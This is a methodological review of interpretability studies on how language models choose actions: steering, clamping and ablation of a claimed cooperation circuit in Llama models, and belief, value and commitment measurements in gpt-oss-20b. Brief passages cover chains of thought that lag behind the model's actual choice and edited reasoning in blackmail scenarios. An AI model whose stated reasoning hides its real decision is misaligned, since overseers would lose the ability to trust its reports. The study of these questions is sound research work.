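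The early lead for "Defect" is the weakest part of the lens evidence. The lens leaves out everything that later layers add, and rescaling turns even two tiny probabilities into a clear preference. An early vector might lie slightly closer to "Defect" for reasons unrelated to the game, so the lens doesn't show that the model first computes the equilibrium and then overrides it.

### From the internal prompts to actual play

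The behavioural runs put each prompt in the model's chat template, whose markers show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The prompts for the internal experiments omit these markers. They also ask for a chain of thought, although the lens reads the model's state before the model has written any.

These differences matter because the final values do not reproduce the model's play. Llama-3-8B gives "Defect" an average probability of 0.607 on the internal prompts. The sampling setting used in the games makes likely answers somewhat more likely, which would raise this to about 0.65. A model that defected at that rate would have a Nash distance of about 0.7, but the observed distance was 0.04. The researchers therefore treat the final values and the model's play as matching only in direction.

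When Llama-3-8B was allowed to continue from one of these prompts, it wrote "Please respond with your answer. I". The lens compares "Cooperate" with "Defect" at a point where the model was about to write neither word. The comparison may still show which way the model leans, but it does not measure a choice.

Llama-3-70B shows a larger mismatch. It stopped cooperating when it played against the defecting Llama-3-8B, but after an artificial history of mutual defection, its probability of cooperation under the lens was 0.821. An experimenter could check whether the final value predicts the next move by repeating the lens analysis on histories from real games, with the chat template in place.

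### Two problems with probes

A linear probe on the activations identified which of the two histories a prompt contained with perfect accuracy at every layer. The design made this task trivial because the opponent had made the same move in every round, so a trace of any single move was enough. The result shows that information about the opponent's moves is available throughout the network, but not that the model keeps track of a changing opponent.

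The researchers also wanted a probe for the model's own choice of the equilibrium action. They could not train one because training requires examples of both answers, and "defect" was the more probable of the two words on all 100 prompts.

An earlier version of the paper reported scores for such a probe. They peaked in layer 2 at 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the researchers chose that layer for their steering vector. They have since withdrawn the finding because they had pooled games from two versions of their code. Pooling can create a false signal. If one version words its prompts differently and also leads to more defection, a probe can predict the choice just by detecting the version. The current paper reports no figure for this probe and takes its steering vector from layer 22.

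### Removing attention heads

To test whether a few attention heads produced the late rise, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos zeroed the outputs of the five heads that attend most to the opponent's past moves. Zeroing any single head changed the probability of cooperation by at most 0.072, and zeroing all five together changed it by 0.041.

A result this small could mean that the ablation code had not removed anything. That happened in an earlier version of the paper, where all seven reported values were copies of the baseline. This time the researchers included a positive control, an intervention that should have a visible effect. Removing all 32 heads in layer 10 changed the probability by 0.220, so the ablations now work.

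The ablations support the claim that these five heads do not carry the override, which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that it is spread across the residual stream. A head that reads the opponent's moves may not push the output towards cooperation. The MLPs, which process each position separately, could also be responsible. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so one could estimate how much each component in layers 24 to 30 adds to the gap between "Cooperate" and "Defect", and then remove those that add the most.

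### Steering and clamping

The interventions on the residual stream had much larger effects. They all used the same vector, the average difference between contrasting activations at layer 22. For steering, the researchers added this vector at layers 20, 22 and 24, at every token of the prompt. For clamping, they fixed the activation's component along the vector at layer 22, at the last token only.

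Without any intervention, the probability of cooperation was 0.393. Steering at a strength of −5 lowered it to 0.005, and steering at +10 raised it to 0.821. Clamping the component at −30 lowered it to almost exactly 0, and clamping at +30 raised it to 0.925. Between these extremes, the probability rose with every increase in the clamped value, giving a Spearman correlation of 1.000. This correlation compares only the order of the values, so the increases need not be equal.

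Negative steering therefore had a much stronger effect for its size than positive steering. The researchers say their override explains why Sun and Zhang's altruism vectors worked better in the positive direction, but in their own experiment the negative direction had the stronger effect.

Clamping also left the model's text readable, while strong steering reduced it to fragments. However, the samples of clamped text are only eight tokens long, and none reaches a choice. At +30, for example, the model wrote "Please make a decision, and we". The experiment shows control over the comparison between two words, but it does not yet show control over the model's move in a game.

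Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts and also tried three random directions. The table gives the probability of cooperation under each:

| Direction | Steered, −5 | Steered, +10 | Steered, +40 | Clamped, −30 | Clamped, +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.821 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| New extraction A | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.996 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
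| New extraction B | 0.018 | 0.464 | 0.998 | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| New extraction C | 0.025 | 0.179 | 0.997 | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random 1 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 2 | 0.128 | 0.684 | 0.157 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random 3 | 0.566 | 0.188 | 0.100 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The new extractions point in almost the same direction, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.98 or more. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Their cosine similarities to the original vector are between −0.016 and −0.011. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016. The original vector is therefore no closer to the new ones than a random vector would be.

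The new vectors also behave differently. Clamping A or C at +30 leaves the probability of cooperation below its normal value of 0.393. Steering along them at +10 also lowers it, although +40 makes cooperation almost certain. This may be because the two sets of prompts differ in what the opponent did. Their average difference should therefore reflect the opponent's record, which is closer to a belief about the other player than to an inclination to cooperate.

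The researchers argue that the original vector is special because only it steers strongly in both directions and gives full control under clamping. They describe the random directions as erratic and inconsistent in sign, but a random direction has no correct sign. Clamping along the third random direction moves the probability between 0.038 and 0.858, nearly as far as the original vector does, and clamping along the first moves it between 0.111 and 0.786. In the slot-machine experiments of Lee, Shin and colleagues, random vectors of the same size had no comparable effect. Here, a clamp of ±30 seems large enough to change the answer along many directions.

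The perfect correlation isn't conclusive either, because almost any direction will produce a steady rise or fall if the gap between the two words' scores changes roughly in proportion to the clamped value. The researchers could run the full sweep on a hundred random directions and report how many do as well as the original.

Clamping at zero would test more directly whether the model uses this direction without intervention. The paper's text samples include a row with a clamp value of 0, where the probability of cooperation is 0.389, and an unsteered row, where it is 0.376. The paper labels both rows as having no intervention. If the first row was a clamp at zero, removing the component along this direction made almost no difference, and the model's normal answer did not depend on it.

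### Changing the words and the games

Another set of tests changed the prompt one feature at a time. The larger models still cooperated when the researchers removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", rescaled the payoffs or deleted the statement about the Nash equilibrium. But when the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, both the constant cooperation and the late rise in the lens disappeared. This suggests that the pattern depends more on the two words than on the payoffs.

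Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested the influence of the words in a different way. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct played the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 20 times in each condition. In half the conditions, Ong swapped the payoffs of the two actions, so that "defect" became the action that helps the other player. A model that follows the payoffs should then change its answer. The table shows how often each model chose "defect", or the neutral label that replaced it, before and after the swap:

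| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Mistral, reasoning | Mistral, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Name removed | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Actions called X and Y | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", even when swapped payoffs made that the selfish choice. In their reasoning, they cited tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that begins by cooperating, and did not account for the swap. When the labels were neutral, both models changed their answers after the swap.

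Ong's results support the claim that familiar words can outweigh the payoffs. But they also show that cooperation does not depend on those words, since both models in the last row usually chose the cooperative action before and after the swap. Newer models also differ in how often they cooperate under neutral labels. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the labels were "Option J" and "Option F", and cooperation over ten rounds ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, as a player might if it cooperated only to protect its payoffs in later rounds.

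The constant cooperation of the larger Llama and Qwen models may also be specific to an older generation of models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. Repetition gives a player another reason to cooperate, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Forty-eight random games

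If the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were hiding a general ability to find equilibria, that ability should appear when the words are gone. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and called the actions "Circle" and "Square". They counted a model as close to equilibrium if its Nash distance was at most 0.1. In a game with one equilibrium and no need to randomise, this means that two copies which err equally often must each choose the equilibrium action at least 95% of the time. The paper's results for each game give these totals:

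| Type of game | Games | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social dilemma | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other games where both players have a dominant action | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Only one player has a dominant action | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equilibria without randomising | 12 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Equilibrium only by randomising | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
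| Total | 48 | 20 (42%) | 8 (17%) | 4 (8%) | 0 |

None of the models came close to Nash play in a game that requires randomising, and Llama-3-70B did not come close in any game. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a word-triggered circuit, "rather than missing competence", suppresses Nash play. Llama-3-70B defected reliably in the named dilemma when it reasoned first, but that prompt included the equilibrium. The random games asked only for an action, so the models might have shown more ability with a chain of thought.

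The threshold is also strict for models whose answers vary by chance. When the researchers made each model always take its most probable answer, Llama-3-8B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in about 22 games instead of 4, and Qwen2.5-72B in 26 instead of 20. Llama-3-70B still did so in only two. Random variation therefore explains part of Llama-3-8B's low score, but not Llama-3-70B's.

According to the paper, no model locked into cooperation on any of the six neutral dilemmas, but Llama-3-8B, which defects when the prompt contains the word "Defect", came close. Its average distance was 1.92 in one dilemma, meaning both copies cooperated about 96% of the time. With its most probable answers, it reached 1.96 in two dilemmas. Neutral labels stop the larger models from always cooperating, but they do not prevent cooperation in general.

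### Whether it is a circuit

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the research programme behind the term "circuits" treated neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Claiming to have found a circuit therefore means identifying the parts of the network that produce the output and explaining how they fit together, which is more than finding a direction that changes the output.

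*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives three criteria for judging whether a circuit explains a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it performs almost as well alone as the full model does. It is complete if it includes every component the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if every component in it is necessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that these criteria are in tension, so a circuit cannot always meet all three.

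Researchers can run these tests even on a mechanism with many components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept a chosen set of attention heads and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. With 79 heads, the model kept about 60% of its margin in favour of the right answer. With 189, it did better than the intact model, while a random set of heads gave a negative margin. The paper says that it has not found a minimal set.

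Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have no comparable set of components to test. Their ablations ruled out five heads but found none that produce the rise towards cooperation. Their steering vector changes the output, but a fresh extraction does not reproduce it. "A late, word-dependent rise towards cooperation in the logit lens" would describe the finding more accurately than "circuit".

The interventions were also on the wrong model for the paper's main claim, stated in its title, that the circuit suppresses Nash play. They were done on Llama-3-8B, the one model that defects anyway. For the models that always cooperate, the only internal evidence comes from the lens. A direct test would be to extract a vector from Llama-3-70B, using ordinary action-only prompts with the chat template, and clamp it during real games. If the model began to defect, the researchers could swap the order of the options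 and then change the labels to "Circle" and "Square". If the vector still controlled the choice with these neutral labels, it would be doing more than making the word "Cooperate" less likely.

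## Beliefs, values and actions of gpt-oss-20b in a grid world

When steering makes a model send more money in a trust game, the transfer alone doesn't show whether its values or its beliefs changed. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated values and beliefs separately in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, then measured how well its actions followed from them.

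The model moved through a small maze that contained no predictor and no copy of the model, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same moves. The study therefore tests the idea, shared by all three theories, that an agent's choices follow from its beliefs and how much it values each outcome. The main finding is that the model's actions fit its estimated beliefs and values better after it has reasoned, but much of this improvement could come from how the researchers estimated those beliefs and values.

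### The key-and-door grid

The maze is a grid of nine rows and nine columns, written as text with one symbol per cell. The agent must reach a goal behind a locked door, so it must first fetch a key. At each step, the model sees the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, writes a chain of thought and chooses UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. If the agent moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The prompt leaves out earlier moves, so each decision depends only on the current state, which consists of the agent's position (one of 39 cells), whether it has the key and whether the door is open. There are 142 possible states. The researchers recorded 200 games, with a total of 3,194 decisions.

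This set-up comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When parts of the grid were hidden in that study, even GPT-5.1 doubled back and walked towards known dead ends. When the whole grid is visible, the model doesn't need to explore or remember, and a planning program can calculate the best move from any cell.

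In Arghal and colleagues' key-and-door mazes, gpt-oss-20b always reached the goal, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of games, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. The detours alone don't show whether the model values keys, perhaps because keys mean progress in many games, or wrongly believes that it needs one.

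### Decoding position, key and door

To estimate the model's beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained three probes on its activations. A small neural network predicted the agent's position, and two linear probes predicted whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers read the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again at the last three tokens of the chain of thought. They multiplied the three predictions to get a probability for each state:

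q(state) ∝ P(position) × P(key) × P(door)

They then set the probability of impossible states to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The probes learned from 80% of the states. On the remaining states, their accuracy was:

| Property | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

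Random guessing would find the exact position 2.6% of the time, so the probes recovered some spatial information in both cases, but much less after reasoning.

In separate runs, the researchers also asked the model directly about the grid. In 33 states selected for a study of failures, it answered 93.9% of questions about neighbouring walls correctly, and nearly all questions about whether the goal or the door was next to it. For three decisions where the model had walked into a wall, it correctly reported when asked that the way was blocked. These cases suggest that a model can have access to a fact and still act against it. But there are only three such cases, and a direct question may prompt the model to look up something it ignored when choosing its move.

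### Inferring values from moves

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relates it to the economists' idea of revealed preference. Okcu and colleagues used a one-step version, which gives each state s a value g(s) and judges a move by the value of the state it leads to. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, the model's probability of choosing a is

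P(a | s) = e^g(T(s, a)) / Σ e^g(T(s, a′))

where the sum covers all four moves. This is the logit model used earlier to infer utilities from pairwise choices, now with four options. If the moves lead to states worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, the agent should choose them about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time.

The value function is a weighted sum of activations, g(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is the average activation over all the times the model was in state s. The researchers chose the weights θ that made the observed moves most probable. They fitted one value function to the moves the model made after reasoning and another to the moves it made when forced to answer immediately.

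An agent's moves can reveal only the differences between the values of states, as with utilities inferred from pairwise choices. A more serious problem is that an agent that wants to reach the goal and always picks the best move behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the goal and always picks the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They argue that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second description, so the researcher has to assume something about how the agent turns values into actions.

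One-step IRL assumes that the agent favours better moves but makes random errors. If gpt-oss-20b made the same mistake whenever it reached a certain cell, the method would count the result as something the model valued. A habit of walking to a useless key would then look like a preference for keys, and the model's actions would seem consistent with its values.

The fitted values predicted the moves only moderately well. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the forced moves and 45.2% of the moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. As a control, the researchers fitted values to a planning program's shortest-path moves instead of the model's. In a separate four-room experiment, this raised the accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations order good and bad moves more cleanly than the model's behaviour does.

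That conclusion may go too far, because if the activations identify the agent's cell, an experimenter could fit almost any set of values to the cells, including values the model doesn't hold. The control can also make the model look less orderly than it is. When two routes are equally short, the program can always take the same one while the model varies between them, which makes the model's moves harder to predict but no worse.

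### The belief–action gap and the value of information

Okcu and colleagues combine the beliefs and values into a measure of regret. Write V(s, a) for g(T(s, a)), the value of the state that action a leads to. If the agent is in state s, its regret for choosing a is the value it gave up:

max V(s, a′) − V(s, a)

where the maximum is over all moves a′. An agent that is unsure of its state has an expected regret, Δ, which averages this quantity over its beliefs q:

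Δ = E[max V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

Some of this regret may be unavoidable. The first term assumes that the agent can choose a different move in each possible state, but an agent that doesn't know its state has to choose one move for all of them. The best it can do is max E[V(s, a′)]. Adding and subtracting that quantity splits the regret into two parts, Δ = R + I:

- R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]
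- I = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

R is the belief–action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best single move given its beliefs. I is the value of perfect information, a standard decision-theoretic measure of how much the agent would gain by learning its state before moving. Neither can be negative, because R's maximum is taken over moves that include the chosen one, and choosing after learning the state can't be worse on average than choosing before.

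Suppose that an agent thinks it is in cell 1 with probability 0.7 and cell 2 with probability 0.3, and that it can move up or right:

| Move | Value in cell 1 | Value in cell 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Best move in each cell | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |

If the agent moves right, its expected regret is 4.3 − 2.2 = 2.1. Moving up is worth 2.8, so R is 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6. The remaining 4.3 − 2.8 = 1.5 is I, which no single move can avoid. If the agent moves up instead, R is zero and I is still 1.5.

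### What could make R fall

Averaged over decisions, the results were:

| Quantity | All 3,194, before | All 3,194, after | 762 in unseen states, before | 762 in unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

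The unseen states are those left out of the probes' training data. Entropy measures how widely the decoded beliefs spread over the possible states. If one move were worth 0.467 more than another, an agent that knew its state and followed the fitted logit model would choose it about 1.6 times as often. For a difference of 0.268, it would choose the better move about 1.3 times as often.

R fell by 43% overall and by 37% in the unseen states, while I and the entropy rose. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs became less precise.

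But blurring the decoded beliefs can lower R even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the agent in the example moves right while a probe gives cell 1 a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.7. Moving up then has an expected value of 3.8 and moving right 1.2, so R is 2.6 and I is 0.25. If a worse probe gives 0.7, R falls to 0.6 and I rises to 1.5, although the agent made the same move with the same values. Expected regret also falls, from 2.85 to 2.1. Each of the four quantities has changed in the direction it did in the study.

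More generally, for a fixed move and fixed values, the average of several beliefs has an R no higher than the average of their separate Rs, and an I no lower than the average of their separate Is. A probe that merges distinct situations into one vague guess therefore tends to make the agent look more consistent.

The study's figures suggest that the effect is large. Before reasoning, R was 0.316 in the 762 decisions in states the probes were not trained on. Given the overall average of 0.467, R must have been about 0.514 in the other 2,432 decisions, where the probes had been trained on the states and the decoded beliefs were sharper. The model's decisions did not depend on which states the researchers used to train the probes, so unless the two sets of states happened to differ, the probes' lower certainty alone reduced R by about 0.20, as much as reasoning did.

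The researchers repeated the analysis on the 2,465 decisions where every probe's top guess was correct both before and after reasoning. R again fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. The problem remains, because a probe can become less certain while its top guess stays correct, and the entropy in this subset rose from 1.106 to 1.811. The subset must also consist almost entirely of states from the probes' training data. If the position probe was right in only 13.1% of the 762 unseen cases after reasoning, at most about 100 of them could qualify.

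There is good reason to doubt that the extra blur reflects uncertainty in the model. After reasoning, the model can still use attention to retrieve the agent's position from the grid in the prompt. The last few reasoning tokens therefore don't need to store that position, especially if the model is about to name a move. The results of Arghal and colleagues fit this account. After the model reasoned, the accuracy of their decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, but the accuracy of a next-move readout rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

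Their comparison of moves with decoded maps also suggests that the model has better information than the probes recover. Averaged over five grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. An agent guided by beliefs as vague as the decoded map should not do better on the true grid than on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues point out that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, and they attribute many failures to inaccurate representations. But some of those matches would occur by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid.

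The value functions may also have contributed to the fall in R. Okcu and colleagues fitted them to the same kind of moves that R evaluates, so a function that predicts the moves better will tend to give a lower R. The function for moves after reasoning predicted 45.2% of them, while the function for forced moves predicted 29.2%. A model that isn't used to answering without reasoning may fall back on a habit such as choosing RIGHT, which values attached to states can't fully capture. The two sets of moves would then really differ, but the lower R wouldn't be evidence that reasoning had brought the model's actions into line with its beliefs.

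The fitting also assumed that the model knew its true state, whereas R assumes that it has only the decoded beliefs. If the model were unsure of its position, the fitting would have attributed some of the mistakes caused by that uncertainty to the model's values.

A better test would change the moves, beliefs and values one at a time. Evaluating both sets of moves with the same beliefs and value function would ensure that any fall in R came from the moves. Changing only the beliefs would show how much the probes contribute. For now, the lower R is good evidence that the three estimates fit together better after reasoning, but weak evidence that the model's moves became more consistent with its own beliefs.

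### When the model settles on a move

The before-and-after comparison doesn't show when the model decides. To find out, Okcu and colleagues cut off the chain of thought at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, added a prompt for an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each move. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) used the same forced-answer method on DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss-120b. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the forced answer usually matched the final answer from the start, well before a reader could tell from the text what the final answer would be. On harder science questions, the forced answers were much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on.

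The grid decisions were more like the harder questions. The move that gpt-oss-20b eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average before it settled. The median commitment point, defined as the earliest tested point after which the favoured move never changed again, was 49% of the way through the chain of thought.

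The model can settle on a favourite move without being confident in it. The median point after which the probability of the final move stayed above 0.8 was 65% of the way through. In 8.9% of the cases where that probability exceeded 0.9 at some point, the model later changed its favourite again.

In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model explicitly committed to its final move in the text. The forced answers had settled earlier in all but one of these, by a median of 523 tokens. This is strong evidence that the text can lag behind the model's choice, but the size of the lag depends on a strict definition. An explicit commitment had to be a concluding sentence that named the move, with no later sentence naming a different one. A model that stated its decision and then double-checked an alternative would count as committing late. Only 37% of all decisions had settled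 before the text first mentioned any candidate move.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model on mathematics, logic and science questions. It defines the boundary differently, as the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence. That sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the question set. Confidence usually changed abruptly, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the second largest, whereas preferences in the grid settled gradually. The selection of examples may explain part of this contrast, because Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

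The reasoning after the boundary still influenced the answer, but less than the reasoning before it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers in the text after the boundary, and the model kept its answer in 72% of cases. When they cut the text off at the boundary and altered half of the numbers in what remained, the model kept its answer in only 27% of cases.

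Changes in the model's favoured move rarely coincided with changes in what it reported about the grid, though they should have if better beliefs drove its choices. Okcu and colleagues asked it about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door throughout 46 decisions. The favoured move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The answers' average accuracy was 82.8% before the model committed to a move and 83.0% afterwards.

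These results rule out a simple account in which the model changes its move because it notices a wall or remembers the key. They don't rule out changes in its beliefs about where a move will eventually lead, because the study's six questions cover only the current state. The model could know every neighbouring cell and still wrongly think that a corridor leads to the door, and none of the questions would detect that mistake.

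### Transplanted reasoning and edited activations

To test whether the chain of thought influences the move, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the prompt from one decision, A, followed by the opening part of the reasoning from another decision, B, which had ended in a different move. They did this for 396 pairs, cutting B's reasoning at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its length, and forced an immediate answer. Depending on the cut, the model gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and A's move 0.13 to 0.17. When given about 90% of B's reasoning, it favoured B's move in 68.9% of pairs, even though the prompt showed A's grid.

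The strong effect of the short transplants is puzzling. In ordinary reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the text, so an opening that short should contain little information about B's choice. The model's default preferences may explain some of the result. With no reasoning, the model gave the eventual move an average probability of 0.66 when that move was RIGHT, but only 0.14 when it was UP or DOWN. If many of the B decisions ended in RIGHT, their move would have had a high probability even without a transplant. Separate results for each move would show whether this happened.

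A second experiment added one sentence to the model's own reasoning, which claimed that the move it currently ranked second was correct. The effect depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make:

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

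A neutral sentence of similar form changed the favoured move in only 9.6% of cases, so the suggestion itself caused most of the switches. However, the model had to answer immediately after reading a sentence that named a move, and it may have just repeated the name. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) let other models continue reasoning after such an edit. In scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing, sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other contexts had small and unstable effects on the final decision, because the models often ignored or overrode them. Sentences that the model could plausibly have written at that point had much larger effects. If gpt-oss-20b could finish its reasoning after the added sentence, it might check the grid again and return to its original move.

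The edits to activations had much weaker effects. They targeted up to 12 tokens at the end of the partial reasoning, just before the text that forced an answer. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same length. Replacing a few dimensions of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the full activations at all 12 tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of pairs at the layer where this worked best.

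Okcu and colleagues had chosen this location because a readout there predicted how decided the model was. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues contrast this success with the failure of the edits, but caution that the information may still affect the move in ways they did not test. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because the readout measured how decided the model was, whereas the edits tried to change which move it chose. A model can be just as decided when it chooses LEFT as when it chooses RIGHT, so a good readout of how decided it is may give no control over which move it chooses.

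The text edits are also stronger than the activation edits. New text changes the activations at every layer, and a transplant replaces the whole argument. An edit to 12 tokens at one layer leaves the rest of the original reasoning in place, and later computation can still use it. Arghal and colleagues found a similar difference in the same model when they patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in another place. Patching any single layer they tested changed none of 456 moves. Patching all the layers at once changed the move, both at the tokens that described the grid and at the token just before the answer.

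That suggests a fairer comparison for the transplant experiment, which is to replace the activations at every layer for the whole of the transplanted reasoning, leave A's words in the context and let the model continue. If it then followed B's reasoning as often as it does when given B's text, the weak results so far would be mainly because each edit changed so little of the model.

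## Where the methods disagree and what it takes to combine them

The studies described so far combined different methods on different models, and rarely used the same prompts for every method:

| Model and subject | Behaviour measured | Readout | Intervention | Main controls | Same prompts throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, Newcomb-like questions | Choices and answers about the theories | None | Constitution in the prompt | Separate capability questions | Text only |
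| 23 models, utilities | Pairwise choices | Linear probes for utility | Fine-tuning of one model | Both option orders, reworded questions | No, the probes read one outcome at a time |
| Kimi K2.6, games against copies | Choices and stated views | None | LoRA | The model before training | No readout |
| Qwen3-32B, EDT and CDT answers | None on the probed prompts | Logistic probe | Steering and LoRA, in separate write-ups | Problems where the theories agree | No free choices to compare with the probe |
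| Gemma-2-9B, risk | 3,000 choices between gambles | Lasso regression | Steering | Word-list vector | No, separate prompts for each step |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, altruism | Six economic games | None | Steering | Separate vector for expectations | No, the vector came from moral dilemmas |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altruism | Economic games | Autoencoder features, logit lens | Patching and steering | Random features, arithmetic puzzles | Partly |
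| Llama-3-8B, cooperation | Repeated games | Logit lens, probe for the opponent's record | Ablation, steering, clamping | Random directions, neutral labels | No, the internal prompts lacked the chat template |
| gpt-oss-20b, grid world | 3,194 moves | Probes for position, key and door | Transplanted text, edited activations | Neutral sentence, random direction | Mostly, on different subsets of decisions |

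The two cases closest to decision theory have complementary gaps: the Kimi experiment has no readout, and the Qwen3-32B probing has no free choices.

Researchers can combine the methods on a single task. Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it a simple decision task with options framed as causing pain or pleasure. They used linear probes to find where the model represents this framing, and steering, patching and ablation to find where it affects the choice. Using one task makes the results comparable, but the methods may still disagree, as several general studies of probing and steering show.

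### Features that a probe can read but the model does not use

A probe can predict a property accurately from directions that have no effect on the model's answer. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) showed this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the activation at the last token of the name. Other researchers had already found a linear direction that controls this answer, so if a probe's direction had no effect, the probe would have failed to find one that does.

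Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of finding the direction. Ordinary least squares finds the weights that best predict the birth year. Ridge regression does the same but penalises large weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that intervening on it has the right effect, without predicting anything.

To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along that direction with the second's. If the model uses the direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s. The results, as mean squared errors, were:

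| Method | Error in predicting birth year (standardised) | Error after intervention (decades²) | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted birth years best, but intervening along its direction was no better than doing nothing. Both gave a squared error of 13.7, which is a typical miss of 3.7 decades. Intervening along the directions found by ridge regression and DAS gave only partial control, reducing the typical miss to 2.7 and 2.5 decades respectively.

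The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

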